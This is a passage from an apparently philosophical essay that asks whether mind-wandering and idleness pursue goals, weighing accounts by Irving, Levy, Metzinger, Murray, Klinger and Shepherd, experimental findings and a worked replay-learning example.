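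Some evidence suggests that the definition fits the ordinary meaning of the word. *Mind-Wandering* describes studies in which 822 people read short stories about a character's thoughts and rated how far her mind was wandering. Whether her thoughts were guided explained at least four times as much of the variation in the ratings as whether they were unrelated to her task, unintentional or independent of her surroundings. The ratings show what people mean by "mind-wandering", but not how often thoughts are really unguided. The phone surveys in which people rated how freely their thoughts were moving come closer to measuring that, but they didn't include a question about whether the person would have felt pulled back. Irving and Thompson's claim that people who break away from rumination feel drawn back to it is, by their own account, a prediction.

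### Could wandering be a series of small goals?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that all thinking is active, compares a wandering mind to someone strolling round a garden. She stops to smell a rose, then goes over to look at something else. Each action has a goal, and the stroll seems aimless only because no single goal unites them. If he is right, the premise is false, because the passenger pursues one small goal after another.

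Irving and Thompson object that most people's working days would then count as mind-wandering. They imagine a man who writes a lecture for ten minutes, answers emails for six and then studies the pigeons across the street for ninety seconds, concentrating on each. No goal unites these activities, so his mind is wandering over the full seventeen and a half minutes but not over the first five, and there is no principled way to choose between the two periods.

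That is a good objection to defining wandering by its lack of unity, but it doesn't refute Carruthers's claim that each short stretch has a goal, which is what threatens the premise. Guidance is a better test of that claim. If the passenger had been pursuing the question of the boiler, even for five seconds, she should have felt some pull back to it when the song interrupted. Some wandering thoughts may well pass this test, since people have half-finished ideas that keep bothering them. The thought of her teacher probably wouldn't, because it is hard to say what would have counted as finishing it.

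### Levy's two counterexamples

Levy argues that Irving's definition includes cases that aren't wandering and excludes cases that are. As an example of the first, he imagines someone running on a treadmill in front of a mildly interesting television show. If anything else caught her eye, she would look at it and feel no pull back to the screen, but nothing does, and she watches to the end. Her mind hasn't wandered, yet her attention counts as unguided under Irving's definition. According to Levy, the problem is that whether her attention stays on the show depends partly on whether anything actually distracts her, while the definition depends only on what would happen if something did.

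Irving could accept that her mind is wandering and say that such cases are too rare to matter. Levy answers that they needn't be rare, since anyone who arrives at an empty gym at six on a Sunday morning and runs for ten minutes might be an example. Irving could also appeal to a remark in his 2021 paper that a person's attention may be guided because the mechanism that normally produces the pull is at work, even if unusual conditions prevent the pull. But a quiet gym isn't unusual, and philosophers have had great trouble saying what "normal conditions" are without making definitions that rely on them trivial.

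A simpler repair would be to require that a wandering mind both lack guidance and move. The runner's attention is free to move but stays where it is, so it would not count as wandering. Irving could easily accept this, since he already describes wandering as drifting from topic to topic. In any case, the treadmill example does not weaken the premise, which requires that wandering minds lack guidance, not that every unguided mind is wandering.

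Levy's other case is a more serious problem for the premise. A reader is engrossed in a novel when a scene about food reminds her of a meal she had on holiday. She imagines giving a dinner party, and then becoming a celebrity chef. At several points she feels pulled back to the book but can't resist the daydream. Her mind is plainly wandering, yet she notices that her attention isn't on the novel, feels uncomfortable about this and is disposed to correct it. Her attention therefore counts as guided under the 2021 definition.

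Irving can't solve this problem by requiring that the correction succeed, because he has already said about the waiter that guidance doesn't require success. He would do better to return to his 2016 formulation, in which a person's attention is guided if she would feel pulled back after being distracted *from her current focus*. The reader's current focus is the dinner party, and if the telephone rang, she would feel no need to return to thinking about it. Her thoughts about the party are therefore unguided, even though she keeps feeling pulled back to the novel. The drawback is that any student whose eye strays to a neighbour's phone counts as mind-wandering for that second, but this seems tolerable.

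This reply requires a narrower premise. The reader is still pursuing the goal of reading her novel, or she would feel no tug, but her passing thoughts don't serve that goal. So a person may be pursuing a goal while her mind wanders, even if no goal is directing her wandering thoughts.

### Voluntarily passive attention

Levy's theory is that a person's mind wanders when she lets something else direct her attention although she could stop it. He relies on an idea, going back to Aristotle, that to act is to exercise a power both to do something and to refrain. Someone who doesn't exercise the power is passive, but she can be passive voluntarily, if she has the power to prevent what is happening and doesn't use it. For example, people can voluntarily fall asleep or let others carry them. In mental life, the relevant power is the ability to direct attention. A person exercises it when she concentrates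 on a proof and briefly lacks it when a siren grabs her attention. When her mind wanders, she has the power but doesn't use it.

The theory also has to distinguish wandering from rumination, and Levy does this by arguing that ruminators lack the power to stop. He cites an experiment in which people sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. Those prone to rumination more often kept to the old rule after hearing that their answers were wrong. Other studies link rumination to trouble shutting out irrelevant information. These results show that ruminators find it harder to change course. But when Levy discusses people whose minds wander a lot because they have limited working memory, he insists that finding something very difficult is not the same as being unable to do it. It is unclear why this distinction should apply to wanderers but not to ruminators.

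Levy's novel reader, the case he built against Irving, raises the same difficulty for his own theory. He describes her as unable to resist her daydreams and as doing her best to return to the book. If she really can't return, then her attention is involuntarily passive, and by Levy's theory her mind isn't wandering. He could say that she has the power to return but finds it hard to use. But then she is using it, though without success, and it is odd to call her passive.

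Still, the two philosophers agree that a wandering mind isn't pursuing a goal. Levy holds that a person whose mind is wandering doesn't choose what she attends to. A skilled driver doesn't choose each glance at the mirror either, but she has chosen to attend to whatever bears on driving, and that limits where she looks. The person whose mind is wandering has made no such choice, so no goal limits her thoughts.

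### Letting the mind wander on purpose

People's own reports also challenge the premise that a wandering mind pursues no goal. In the laboratory, people say they let their minds wander on purpose in up to about 40 per cent of the episodes they report. In daily life, the share is about half in each study that measured it, according to Philosophy Talk's *The Power of Thought*. If so much wandering is intentional, people seem to be pursuing a goal during much of it.

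The distinction between intentional and unintentional wandering does mark a real difference. In *Can the Mind Wander Intentionally?*, Murray and Krasich describe an experiment in which Paul Seli and two colleagues gave people an easy or a difficult version of a task that required them to respond to most items but hold back for rare ones. The two groups reported about the same amount of wandering overall, but the group with the easy version reported more intentional wandering, and the group with the difficult version reported more unintentional wandering.

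Murray and Krasich doubt that these people were really letting their minds wander. They argue that intentional wandering is inconsistent with the standard definition of mind-wandering as task-unrelated thought. Their core argument has four premises.

1. A mind is wandering when, and only when, it has a thought unrelated to the person's task.
2. If a person intends to do something now, doing it becomes her task.
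3. A thought is related to a task if it contributes to performing it.
4. The thoughts that occur in an episode of wandering contribute to the wandering.

Suppose someone intends to let her mind wander. Wandering becomes her task, and her thoughts are related to that task because they contribute to it. If mind-wandering is defined as thought unrelated to one's task, then her mind isn't wandering.

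She might instead intend something else, such as a rest, and wander as part of resting. In the same way, someone who intends to walk home moves her feet intentionally without forming an intention about each step. Murray and Krasich reply that a thought she needs in order to rest is related to resting, so it is also on task. They also deny that her wandering can be an intentional side effect of resting, because they hold that a foreseen side effect is intentional only if the person could have intended it directly. That is why someone who puts her head on a pillow on purpose doesn't thereby fall asleep on purpose. They conclude that psychologists must give up either the standard definition or intentional mind-wandering, without saying which.

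They suggest that psychologists who keep the definition can say the people in these experiments were doing something else. A woman who thinks about next month's holiday while trimming a hedge may be having a focused daydream. A driver on an empty road who turns his mind to a paper he is writing has switched tasks, because the road is no longer worth his full attention. Participants may call these episodes mind-wandering because the experimenter set them a different task, or because they like to appear in control. People also describe their intentional episodes as less vague than their unintentional ones, which fits this suggestion.

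However, this argument uses the word "task" in two senses. In the laboratory it means whatever the experimenter asked for, but in the second premise it means whatever the person intends to do, and a person can coherently intend to think about something other than the experimenter's task. The reports can therefore be accurate, but many may come from people who were planning a holiday or writing a paper in their heads. Those episodes have a goal and don't drift, so they provide little evidence about whether drifting thoughts have one.

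The remaining case is a person in a dull lecture who decides to let her thoughts go where they like. Irving calls this a limit case of action, in which someone actively cultivates passivity. She intends to let her mind drift, but she doesn't intend any of the thoughts that come up. Levy could reply similarly, since he allows that people can choose who or what selects the objects of their attention. He also suspects that some people who report intending to wander merely noticed that they could have stopped and didn't. Murray and Krasich add that nobody can start wandering on command, so the intention may be to keep wandering after it has already begun.

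Her goal can even guide her up to a point. If she catches herself working out her tax return, she may feel that this isn't what she sat back for, and let it go. She then goes back to drifting, but not to any particular topic. A goal-based model could use her wish for a break to predict that she will stop taking notes and gaze at the ceiling, but not that she will think of groceries before camping.

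### Losing control of one's thoughts

Irving and Levy both treat wandering as something a person can notice and stop, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger does not. In *Why is Mind Wandering Interesting for Philosophers?* (2017), he describes wandering as a loss of mental autonomy, the ability to control one's own mental functions, such as attention, planning and deliberation. The most important part of this autonomy is what he calls veto control, the ability to stop a train of thought. It fades gradually when the mind wanders, and people usually don't notice that it has gone. He grants that people often start an episode deliberately, but thinks it becomes unintentional as it unfolds.

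There is good evidence against defining mind-wandering this way. Irving and Thompson report that in studies of reading, people said they had known all along that their minds were wandering at least as often as they said they had only just noticed. Levy adds that people can stop doing something without knowing that they are doing it. Someone who offends you by sticking out his tongue can stop offending you by pulling it in, even if he doesn't know he is being offensive. Similarly, a reader thinking about coffee can go back to her page without first telling herself that her mind has wandered. Loss of veto control also fails to distinguish mind-wandering from rumination, or from being so engrossed in an idea that one forgets oneself.

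Metzinger opposes the premise, even though on his account wandering is no more an action than breathing is. He distinguishes actions, in which a conscious representation of a goal plays a central part, from behaviours, which are purposeful without one, and he classes wandering as mental behaviour. He argues that a person has many goals competing for her attention at any moment, and that thoughts that seem to come from nowhere may come from goals she can't introspect. He speculates that much wandering is a way to avoid thoughts that would hurt one's self-esteem. He also thinks it would be strange for evolution to have produced a process that is so common and uses so much energy if it served none of the organism's needs.

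The evolutionary point gives a reason to think that wandering has a function, but not that it has a goal. Hidden goals are a better objection, but they would have to guide a train of thought as well as start it. If the passenger were avoiding a painful subject, her thoughts should turn away whenever they came near it, by whatever route, and this would be guidance even if she were unaware of it. Metzinger offers avoidance as a hypothesis, and it is unclear how many idle thoughts it would explain. Irving's definition would miss such cases because it depends on what a person would notice and feel.

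### Failing to keep watch

In *Vigilance and mind wandering*, Murray defends the standard definition by relating wandering to the goals a person has but isn't attending to. People have many plans and can't keep them all in mind, so they need some way of noticing when it's time to act on one. Murray calls this capacity vigilance. It includes watching for the right moment, bringing the right intention to mind and keeping it there until the job is done. In his sense, a thought is unrelated to a task if it stops the person from noticing something that would have helped her perform the task reliably. Her mind is wandering when she has such thoughts, provided they don't come directly from something she perceives.

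Murray's running example is a graduate student who bakes a cake for a dinner party. If thoughts of his wedding keep him from checking the dough, his mind is wandering. After the party he sits on the porch, watches the sunset and thinks of nothing much. Cases like this, in which the person has no task, are a standard objection to defining mind-wandering as task-unrelated thought. Murray replies that the student still has standing policies, such as helping his fiancée when she asks, and that his drifting thoughts make him less likely to hear her. Drifting thoughts likewise make the passenger on the train less likely to notice her station.

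On this account, rumination counts as wandering, because brooding also keeps people from watching what they are doing. Murray thinks that those who deny this are assuming that wandering depends on how thoughts move. He admits that he has no precise rule for cases like the porch. Sleepiness makes people less watchful too, and he leaves open whether every state that interferes in this way should count as wandering.

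Murray solves Irving's puzzle with an idea from economics. The longer someone works at one thing, the more she gives up by not attending to others. At some point control shifts, without disappearing, to a looser state in which she drifts among several of her goals. Her commitments and values affect both when this happens and what comes to mind. Murray notes that his proposal is close to one by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd. He calls the looser state "plural pursuit", but his account denies the premise less directly than that name suggests. He says that wandering is neither intentional nor an exercise of mental agency, that nobody can complete it, and that it cannot be done well or badly. Pursuing a goal normally allows for success and failure, so what he describes is closer to being influenced by several goals than to pursuing them.

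### What is left of the premise

If a goal is anything a person wants that affects what she thinks, the premise is false, because people's goals often cause their wandering thoughts. None of these philosophers needs to deny this. The premise is also false if it means that people have no goals while their minds wander. Levy's reader still wants to finish her chapter, and Murray's account of wandering requires the wanderer to have plans that she neglects.

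The premise is most plausible when "goal" means an outcome that keeps thought on course. Irving and Levy both support it in this sense, and Levy holds that the wanderer has made no choice that would limit where her thoughts go. Murray's account is compatible with it, while Metzinger's would count against it only if unconscious goals guide wandering thoughts as well as trigger them. The argument from idleness should therefore claim only that, in much wandering, no goal guides the sequence of thoughts. Someone who holds that the mind computes with goals can accept this and still say that goals influence which thoughts arise, but not that a wandering mind is working towards those goals.

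## How goals shape wandering thought, and what wandering is for

A defender of goal-based models can accept that no goal steers a wandering mind from one thought to the next and still deny that this is much of a problem. She can point out that people's goals affect what they think about when their minds wander, and that wandering may help them reach those goals later. If so, someone who knew the train passenger's goals could guess roughly what she would think about, and her twenty minutes at the window would be useful to her as an agent, much as sleep is. There is good evidence that goals affect the content of wandering thoughts, although the effects are often small. The evidence that wandering is useful is weaker, and even a useful process need not have a goal.

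### Klinger's theory of current concerns

In *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams*, the psychologist Eric Klinger (2013) argues that people's goals determine, directly or indirectly, what they think and dream about. When a person commits to a goal, she enters a latent state that he calls a current concern, which lasts until she reaches the goal or gives it up, whether or not she is thinking about it. This state makes her respond more readily to anything connected with the goal, and it leads to wandering thoughts in the following steps.

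1. The person comes across a cue to her goal, such as a word, a sight or one of her own passing thoughts.
2. She has a slight emotional response, which starts about a third of a second later, before she is conscious of it. The more she values the goal, the stronger this response is and the more likely she is to react further.
3. If she can do something about the goal there and then, she tends to act or to plan deliberately.
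4. If she can't, her response remains a thought or an image, or part of a dream if she is asleep.
5. That thought may contain a cue to another of her goals, and the process starts again.

Suppose the passenger sees steam rising from a factory beside the canal. It reminds her of her boiler, which she can't mend from a train, so she only thinks about it. Klinger adds that such thoughts are more common when a person's task is easy and she has little to lose by neglecting it. They are also short. Volunteers he trained to estimate brief intervals judged that a typical stretch of thought in daily life lasted 5 seconds. A few long stretches raised the average to 14 seconds, which gives about 4,000 stretches in a waking day.

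The evidence for the emotional step is modest. In one experiment, 158 German students rated from 0 to 5 how much their thoughts concerned an unfinished activity or goal. The average rating was 2.18 when their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had just risen spontaneously, and 1.88 when it had been steady.

Although the theory gives goals a large role, it doesn't imply that wandering thoughts pursue them. Klinger borrows the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's distinction between operant activity, which aims at getting something, and respondent activity, a reflex-like reaction to a stimulus. He classes mind-wandering as respondent. On his account, the passenger's thought about the boiler is more like salivating at the smell of bread than going to the baker's. This agrees with Irving's view that a goal can cause a wandering thought without guiding it.

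### Experiments that change what people think about

Klinger tested the first step by interviewing people about their goals and, some days later, playing them two stories at once, one in each ear. At certain points he had changed a few words in one story to match one of the listener's goals, and in the other to match someone else's. Listeners used a switch to show which story they were following, and the tape stopped from time to time so that they could report their thoughts. On average, they had thoughts related to 3.73 of the passages about their own goals in each session, and to 1.95 of the others. They also remembered twice as many of the passages about their own goals as of the others. The difference disappeared when they heard tapes made for other people.

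In a similar experiment with only seven participants, researchers played words to people sleeping in a laboratory and woke them a few seconds later. Words related to the sleeper's own goals appeared in some form in 34 per cent of dream reports, compared with 11 per cent for words related to someone else's goals. A sleeping person can't be trying to please the experimenter, so this is a useful check on the results from people who were awake.

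Other experimenters have given people a new concern. During the Vietnam War, John Antrobus and colleagues had students listen to a radio programme in a waiting room. Half of them heard a false bulletin that China had entered the war and that draft boards were calling up all eligible men. These students reported many more off-task thoughts during the dull task that followed, often about what the news would mean for them.

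Morsella and colleagues (2010) used a milder method in the experiment with the quiz on the American states. According to Joshua Shepherd's *Why does the mind wander?* (2019), they told some participants about the quiz and then gave them a different task, and about 70 per cent of these participants' off-task thoughts were about US geography. The effect is large, but participants who expected a quiz had a good reason to revise for it. Some may have been going through the states on purpose, like the student who plans her holiday during a lecture, and that would also count as off-task thought.

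Mac Giolla and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of having a goal. They gave some people a real task to do later and told others to pretend they had it. Both groups had the task in mind, but those who intended to do it reported much more spontaneous thought about it.

Making a plan can reduce intrusive thoughts about unfinished goals. In *Consider it done!* (2011), Masicampo and Baumeister found that such goals caused intrusive thoughts while people read something unrelated. In one experiment, people wrote about two pressing tasks, and half of them also wrote down how they would do each one. While reading a story afterwards, 65 per cent of those without plans reported off-task thoughts at least once, compared with 33 per cent of those with plans. This complicates Klinger's theory, because the planners hadn't reached their goals or given them up. It is also some of the best evidence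 for goal-based models. Thoughts that return until there is a plan, and then stop, seem to serve a purpose, though recurring thoughts are also the ones that least resemble drifting.

### Planting cues to personal goals

A radio bulletin can make people's minds wander more for an hour, but that doesn't show what set off any particular thought. In *Dispatching the wandering mind?*, McVay and Kane (2013) tried to set off single episodes of mind-wandering. Students first filled in several questionnaires, including one about their goals and worries. Two days later, a different experimenter gave them a long, tedious task in which they had to press a key when a word flashed on a screen in lower case and hold back when it was in capitals. Some of the words formed hidden messages about the student's own goals. For example, a student who wanted to grow a beard would see "increase", "facial" and "hair"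 one after another. Control messages referred to things that didn't concern the student. Soon after each message, students reported what they had just been thinking about.

| Experiment | Students | Off task after words about own goals | Off task after control words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 44.4% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 64 | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 57 | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| 4 | 67 | 44.4% | 43.9% |

McVay and Kane put the increase at 3 to 4 percentage points across the four experiments, an effect size of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few students seem to have guessed how the two sessions were connected, since no more than 8 per cent in any experiment mentioned their goals when asked.

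The effect varied across experiments. In the first, the messages worked only at the shortest of three distances from the question, and in the fourth only at the longest. The messages had no consistent effect on mistakes in the task. The main measure also counted every kind of off-task thought, so a student who saw the words about his beard and then thought about lunch added to the effect. Still, the task gave students no reason to attend to what the words meant, and a cue that someone notices in ordinary life may well have a stronger effect. If the figures are right, roughly 46 of every hundred answers that followed the planted words were off-task, and the words account for only three or four of those. The other episodes may have come from cues in the students' own thoughts, as Klinger would expect, but this experiment can't show that they did.

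### When thoughts change topic

In *Why do we think?*, Mildner and Tamir (2024) looked for the influence of goals in the order of people's thoughts. Between April 2020 and May 2021 they collected 3,359 responses from 1,679 people, who spoke or typed their thoughts as they occurred. Software divided each response into single thoughts and marked where the topic changed.

Mildner and Tamir's method comes from research on how people search their memories. Someone asked to name animals will usually list several pets, then some farm animals, then perhaps some fish, moving on when new examples of one kind become hard to find. The timing of each switch reflects the person's goal of naming as many animals as possible. Mildner and Tamir reasoned that if spontaneous thought keeps people focused on their concerns, a new topic should begin with a thought closely related to a concern, and later thoughts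 should be less and less related to it until the topic changes again. If spontaneous thought serves memory, the amount of episodic detail (detail about particular events) should likewise start high and fall until the topic changes.

The researchers had no record of each person's goals, so they counted words related to the Covid-19 pandemic, which worried nearly everyone at the time.

| What they measured | Prediction | After a change of topic | Leading up to the next change |
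|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic detail | Falls throughout | −0.019 | −0.022 |
| Pandemic-related words | Fall throughout | −0.080 | +0.064 |

These numbers are standardised coefficients. The −0.019 means that a thought one standard deviation later in its topic contains about a fiftieth of a standard deviation less episodic detail. This small effect is statistically significant because there were so many thoughts to analyse, but a thought's place in its topic explains well under a tenth of one per cent of the variation in episodic detail, and less than one per cent of the variation in pandemic-related words.

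The last figure in the table shows that pandemic-related content rose as a change of topic approached. It should have fallen if people moved on when a topic no longer touched on their concerns. Mildner and Tamir acknowledge that this is inconsistent with the idea that people change topic to stay focused on their concerns. They still conclude that concerns strongly shape spontaneous thought, partly because people who were more worried about the pandemic mentioned it more and showed a steeper fall in pandemic-related content after a change of topic. One possible explanation for the rise is that the pandemic connected many topics. Someone describing a holiday might end by mentioning the virus that cancelled it, then turn to her mother's health. In that case, people's worries would have affected the order of their thoughts, but people wouldn't have been changing topic to stay focused on those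 worries.

It is also uncertain how much of wandering thought is related to goals. Mildner and Tamir cite an average of 47 per cent, which leaves about half of people's thoughts unaccounted for. Poulos, Zamani and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the appraisal structure of spontaneous thoughts*, give the example of someone cooking dinner who suddenly thinks about the lifespan of penguins, which have never meant anything to her. Klinger could call her idle curiosity a goal, since he counts finding out more about something as one. But if any passing interest is a goal, the claim that goals determine what people think about hardly excludes anything.

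### Goals and functions

The defender also claims that wandering is useful, which would give it a function but not necessarily a goal. The heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood, and a reflex even corrects for drops in blood pressure by speeding it up, but neither requires a representation of an outcome.

Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps explain why animals have hearts. The heart also makes a sound with every beat, which is useful to doctors, but the sound has no function because it doesn't explain why animals have them. Wandering thoughts might have a function, or they might be a by-product like the sound.

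Klinger thinks wandering thoughts must have a function, like the heart's pumping, rather than being a by-product, like its sound. Like Metzinger, he argues that something so common, which depends on a brain network that uses so much energy, must have evolved because it helped people survive. But being common doesn't show that something has a function, since the heart's sound is as common as its beat. Energy use is a better argument, but the relevant figure is how much more energy a wandering mind uses than an equally wakeful mind that isn't wandering, and that can't be worked out from the network's total.

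Klinger also argues that every adaptation must serve the pursuit of goals in some way, since animals have to pursue food and mates to survive and reproduce. Even if he is right, an adaptation can serve that pursuit without aiming at anything itself, as the heart does.

Some researchers think dreams have no function. Fox, Nijeboer and colleagues (2013), in *Dreaming as mind wandering*, mention this view among several others and describe the specific benefits proposed for dreaming and mind-wandering as largely speculative. They also argue that dreaming is an intensified form of mind-wandering. If they are right, anyone who thinks dreams have no function needs a reason to think daydreams have one.

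### Memory and replay

Researchers have since found more direct evidence that wandering helps memory. Shelat and Schooler review an experiment in which people learned a list of things to do, performed another task and then explored a virtual city where they had to carry out the list. Those whose minds wandered more during the other task remembered more of the list. In another experiment, sounds and pictures from an earlier lesson reminded people of it, and those whose thoughts returned to the lesson most benefited most from the reminders. Shelat and Schooler regard the evidence as far from conclusive. Much of it also concerns thoughts about the material that people later had to remember. It isn't surprising that such thoughts help memory, and this gives no reason to expect a benefit from thoughts about unrelated things.

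The evidence that mind-wandering helps learning is also mixed. Vékony and colleagues (2025) found that people whose minds wandered early in a task picked up a hidden pattern in it sooner, even though wandering made them less accurate at the time. But of two earlier studies with different tasks, one found that wandering impaired such learning and the other found no relation.

Replay is the best-understood way an idle brain could improve itself. During sleep and quiet waking rest, cells in the hippocampus become active again in sequences that correspond to earlier experiences, often in a new order. In his dissertation, *How We Think* (2025), the philosopher Frederik Junker explains that replaying a route to a reward raises the value the brain assigns to choices along that route. A simple learning rule can explain this effect.

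Suppose a rat walks through a corridor of five places, or states, and finds food worth 1 at the end. For each state it stores a value V, its estimate of the reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. All the values start at zero. Whenever the rat moves from a state s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r, it updates the value of s by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)].

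The learning rate α determines how much each experience changes the old estimate, and the discount γ determines how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the new value of a state is the reward received on leaving it plus 0.9 times the value of the next state.

On its first run the rat learns nothing in the first four states, because it receives no reward there and the next state still has a value of zero. The fifth state gains a value of 1 when the rat reaches the food. Suppose the rat then sits still while its brain replays the remembered steps, starting with the last. The fourth state gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the third gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on back to the entrance.

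| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After replay | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the first state also had a side door with food worth 0.5 just behind it, the rat would take that door without replay, since it expects nothing from the corridor. After replay, it expects 0.656 from the corridor and walks on to the larger reward. It would have needed four more runs to learn as much without replay.

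The replay has no goal. It doesn't represent better choices as an outcome, and if it strayed to a memory of some other corridor, nothing would bring it back. It doesn't have to happen in a helpful order either. If the rat's brain picked one of the five steps at random each time, it would take 20 picks on average to fill in the missing values, instead of four. Replay can also do harm by spreading a value that is now false, as it would if someone had since removed the food.

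Junker cites evidence that brains favour the memories whose replay would most improve later decisions. A rule with no goal could produce this preference, though a defender of goal-based models might see a hidden goal in it. In the corridor, always replaying the step that would change a stored value the most gives exactly the helpful order, from the last state back to the first, and requires only comparing numbers already in memory.

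It isn't clear how much of this applies to conscious thought. Replay sequences take milliseconds, as Junker notes, while a typical wandering thought lasts several seconds. He suggests that replay can set off longer chains of imagined scenes and general knowledge. If it does, all the benefit might come from the replay, and the daydream might be only a side effect.

### Exploration and the search for better goals

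The philosopher Chandra Sripada proposes that wandering is a form of exploration. Focused thought uses what a person already knows, while wandering adds to that knowledge and may reveal new opportunities. In *Is the wandering mind a planning mind?*, Junker and Thor Grünbaum (2024) describe three ways Sripada thinks the mind might switch between focused thought and wandering. Wandering might be the default whenever focused thought isn't needed, or the brain might alternate between the two at a suitable rate. Or focused thought might yield less the longer it continues, until wandering becomes the better use of the person's time.

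Shepherd goes further and proposes that mind-wandering itself has a goal. He starts from a theory that the brain's control system continually estimates how worthwhile it is to concentrate on the current task, weighing the expected reward against the effort and the other things the person could be doing. He suggests that when the estimate falls too low, the system searches for a more rewarding goal, and that unintentional mind-wandering is this search. The person doesn't decide to begin it and usually doesn't notice it starting. The search tends to turn up goals she already has, because remembering a goal is easier than inventing one.

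This proposal would help goal-based models most, because it treats wandering as an attempt to find something. Shepherd also makes two testable predictions that Klinger's theory doesn't. Making the current task less valuable should increase wandering even if none of the person's other goals has become more prominent. And if the surroundings look promising, people should attend to them instead of to their own concerns. The existing evidence on rewards doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since both imply that people's minds wander less when more is at stake. Shepherd also draws on a finding that people with more working memory wander more during easy tasks, but a preregistered attempt to replicate it failed.

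If the passenger's control system were searching for something better to do, her wandering should also tend to stop when she thinks of something good, and unpromising thoughts should give way to better ones. Instead she goes from the boiler to half a song. She might be searching badly, but then the hypothesis needs other evidence that she is searching. Shepherd himself accepts that some wandering may be completely unguided, with one idea activating another because they are connected in memory. He suggests that the control system could take over if a valuable goal came up.

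Junker makes the stronger claim that mind-wandering is an actively guided process of learning. He argues that people leave a topic when it stops yielding much that is new, so something must be monitoring the yield. His best evidence for efficient switching comes from tasks like naming animals, where people do have a goal. He also notes that a random walk through memory would tend to stay within a topic and leave it only occasionally, because related ideas have more connections with one another than with other ideas. Clusters of related thoughts are therefore not good evidence of monitoring. The evidence from freely reported thoughts is mainly the very small decline in episodic detail that Mildner and Tamir found.

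### Whether wandering unsettles plans

If wandering is a search for better goals, it might make people change their minds often. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that plans are useful only if people mostly stick to them. Someone who reconsidered her summer holiday plans every day would gain little from having made them, and her friends couldn't rely on her. Junker and Grünbaum consider an argument that wandering threatens planning. If wandering explores alternatives, and exploring alternatives leads people to reconsider their intentions, then people would reconsider them constantly, because their minds wander so often.

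They reply that a wandering thought can be relevant to a plan without leading the person to reconsider it. In one of their examples, Zara plans to go to the cinema at the weekend, and her mind drifts to which film to see and when to book, which fills in the details of her plan. In another, Malik has decided to visit his sister when he remembers that she is moving house and could do with some help, which gives him another reason to go. In a third, Esme has agreed to go hiking and remembers that there is a festival the same week. Of the three, only Esme has reason to reconsider her plan, and once she begins weighing the festival against the hike, she is deliberating and her mind is no longer wandering.

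Several findings suggest that Zara's case is more typical than Esme's. Junker and Grünbaum cite a study in which 38 per cent of wandering thoughts about the future concerned the same day and another 27 per cent the following week, when most people's larger plans are already fixed. According to *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, everyday thoughts about the future are mostly about tasks and activities people have already planned. These thoughts are more often spontaneous than deliberate, and they seem to make people more likely to do what they planned. People whose minds wander more during an easy task also tend to choose a larger reward later over a smaller one now, although Klinger points out that patience might cause the wandering, or something else might cause both.

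Junker and Grünbaum add that people have a general habit of not reconsidering their plans, which would protect those plans from most passing thoughts. This is plausible, but they know of no study that has asked people whether their wandering thoughts led them to reconsider a plan, fill it in or find a new reason for it. They also warn that, because repeatedly imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, wandering might gradually change a person's beliefs until it would be rational to revise a plan she never consciously questioned.

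If their account is right, it fits Shepherd's proposal only when the search is mostly for ways to carry out goals the person already has. Wandering of that kind is more useful to a planner, and it makes the passenger's afternoon easier to predict, since she will probably still get off at her station and ring the plumber.

### Whether a function rescues the goal-based model

A defender of goal-based models might say that an agent who wanted to do well but couldn't think of everything at once would set aside time for replay and exploration. The rat in the corridor does better because its brain replays old steps while it rests. An engineer designing such an animal to find as much food as possible would include replay, and natural selection might have produced it for similar reasons. On this view, wandering helps people achieve their goals, and a goal-based model of the whole person can include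 it.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that wandering is a waste of time, or that a sensible agent would never do it. But it doesn't show that a goal guides the wandering. The engineer has the goal of making an animal that finds food, and the animal may have the goal of reaching the food, but neither goal guides the replay. Evolution has no goals at all. So the argument shows why a well-designed agent would have states in which no goal guides its thoughts. The premise in dispute was that people have such states, and a successful account of what wandering is for would explain why that premise is true rather than refute it.

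The reply helps someone who uses goals only to predict behaviour. She can expect people's minds to wander more when they are resting or when their task is worth little, and their thoughts to turn to unfinished business more often than by chance. She still can't predict single thoughts. Someone who believes that the mind computes with goals has to allow for processes, such as replay, that work without a goal.

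### What would show that some wandering has no function

A function explains why a process exists, so to show that some kind of wandering has none, researchers would have to show that it brings no benefit or that its benefits don't explain why people do it. It wouldn't be enough to find that wandering is sometimes harmful, since hearts have a function even though they sometimes fail, or that wandering thoughts come up at random, since the rat still learned its corridor from random replay.

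One useful experiment would compare people whose minds wander while they rest after a lesson with people who rest just as quietly but keep their minds blank or on something simple. If both groups remembered the lesson equally well, and their brain recordings showed the same amount of replay, the conscious wandering would have added nothing to memory. Similar comparisons could test whether mind-wandering helps with planning, solving problems or finding better goals.

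Thoughts like the one about penguins need a separate test, because mind-wandering might be useful overall even if this kind is not. Researchers could record people's goals and recent experiences in advance, collect thoughts unrelated to either, and follow people long enough to see whether they ever use those thoughts. The timing of the thoughts would also matter. Klinger reports that off-task thoughts become more frequent as a tedious task goes on, presumably because people are tired or bored. If unconnected thoughts came mainly when people were too tired to concentrate, and came just as often when distraction was dangerous, they would look more like a lapse of control than a way of exploring.

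No experiment can rule out a function that nobody has thought of yet. But biologists can conclude that the heart's sound has no function without ruling out every possible use, because closing valves and moving blood fully explain the sound. Similarly, if the connections in a person's memory and a brain that stays active at rest fully explained why she thinks of penguins, there would be no reason to suppose that the thought has a function.

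## Idleness and actions done for no purpose

Idleness is harder for defenders of goal-based models to set aside than mind-wandering. Economists and psychologists built these models mainly to explain what people do, so a defender could concede that the models don't explain wandering thoughts and lose little, as long as people act for goals. But an idle person also acts. She may hum, pick at the bark of a tree or walk round the garden, and if someone asked why, she might truthfully answer that she had no reason.

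### Telling idleness from its neighbours

A person is idle when they are awake and able to act but pursue no task. Suppose a woman sits on her back step after lunch. She watches a cat, scrapes some moss off a brick with a stick, and goes in when it gets cold. Her neighbors could sit on their steps in much the same way for quite different reasons.

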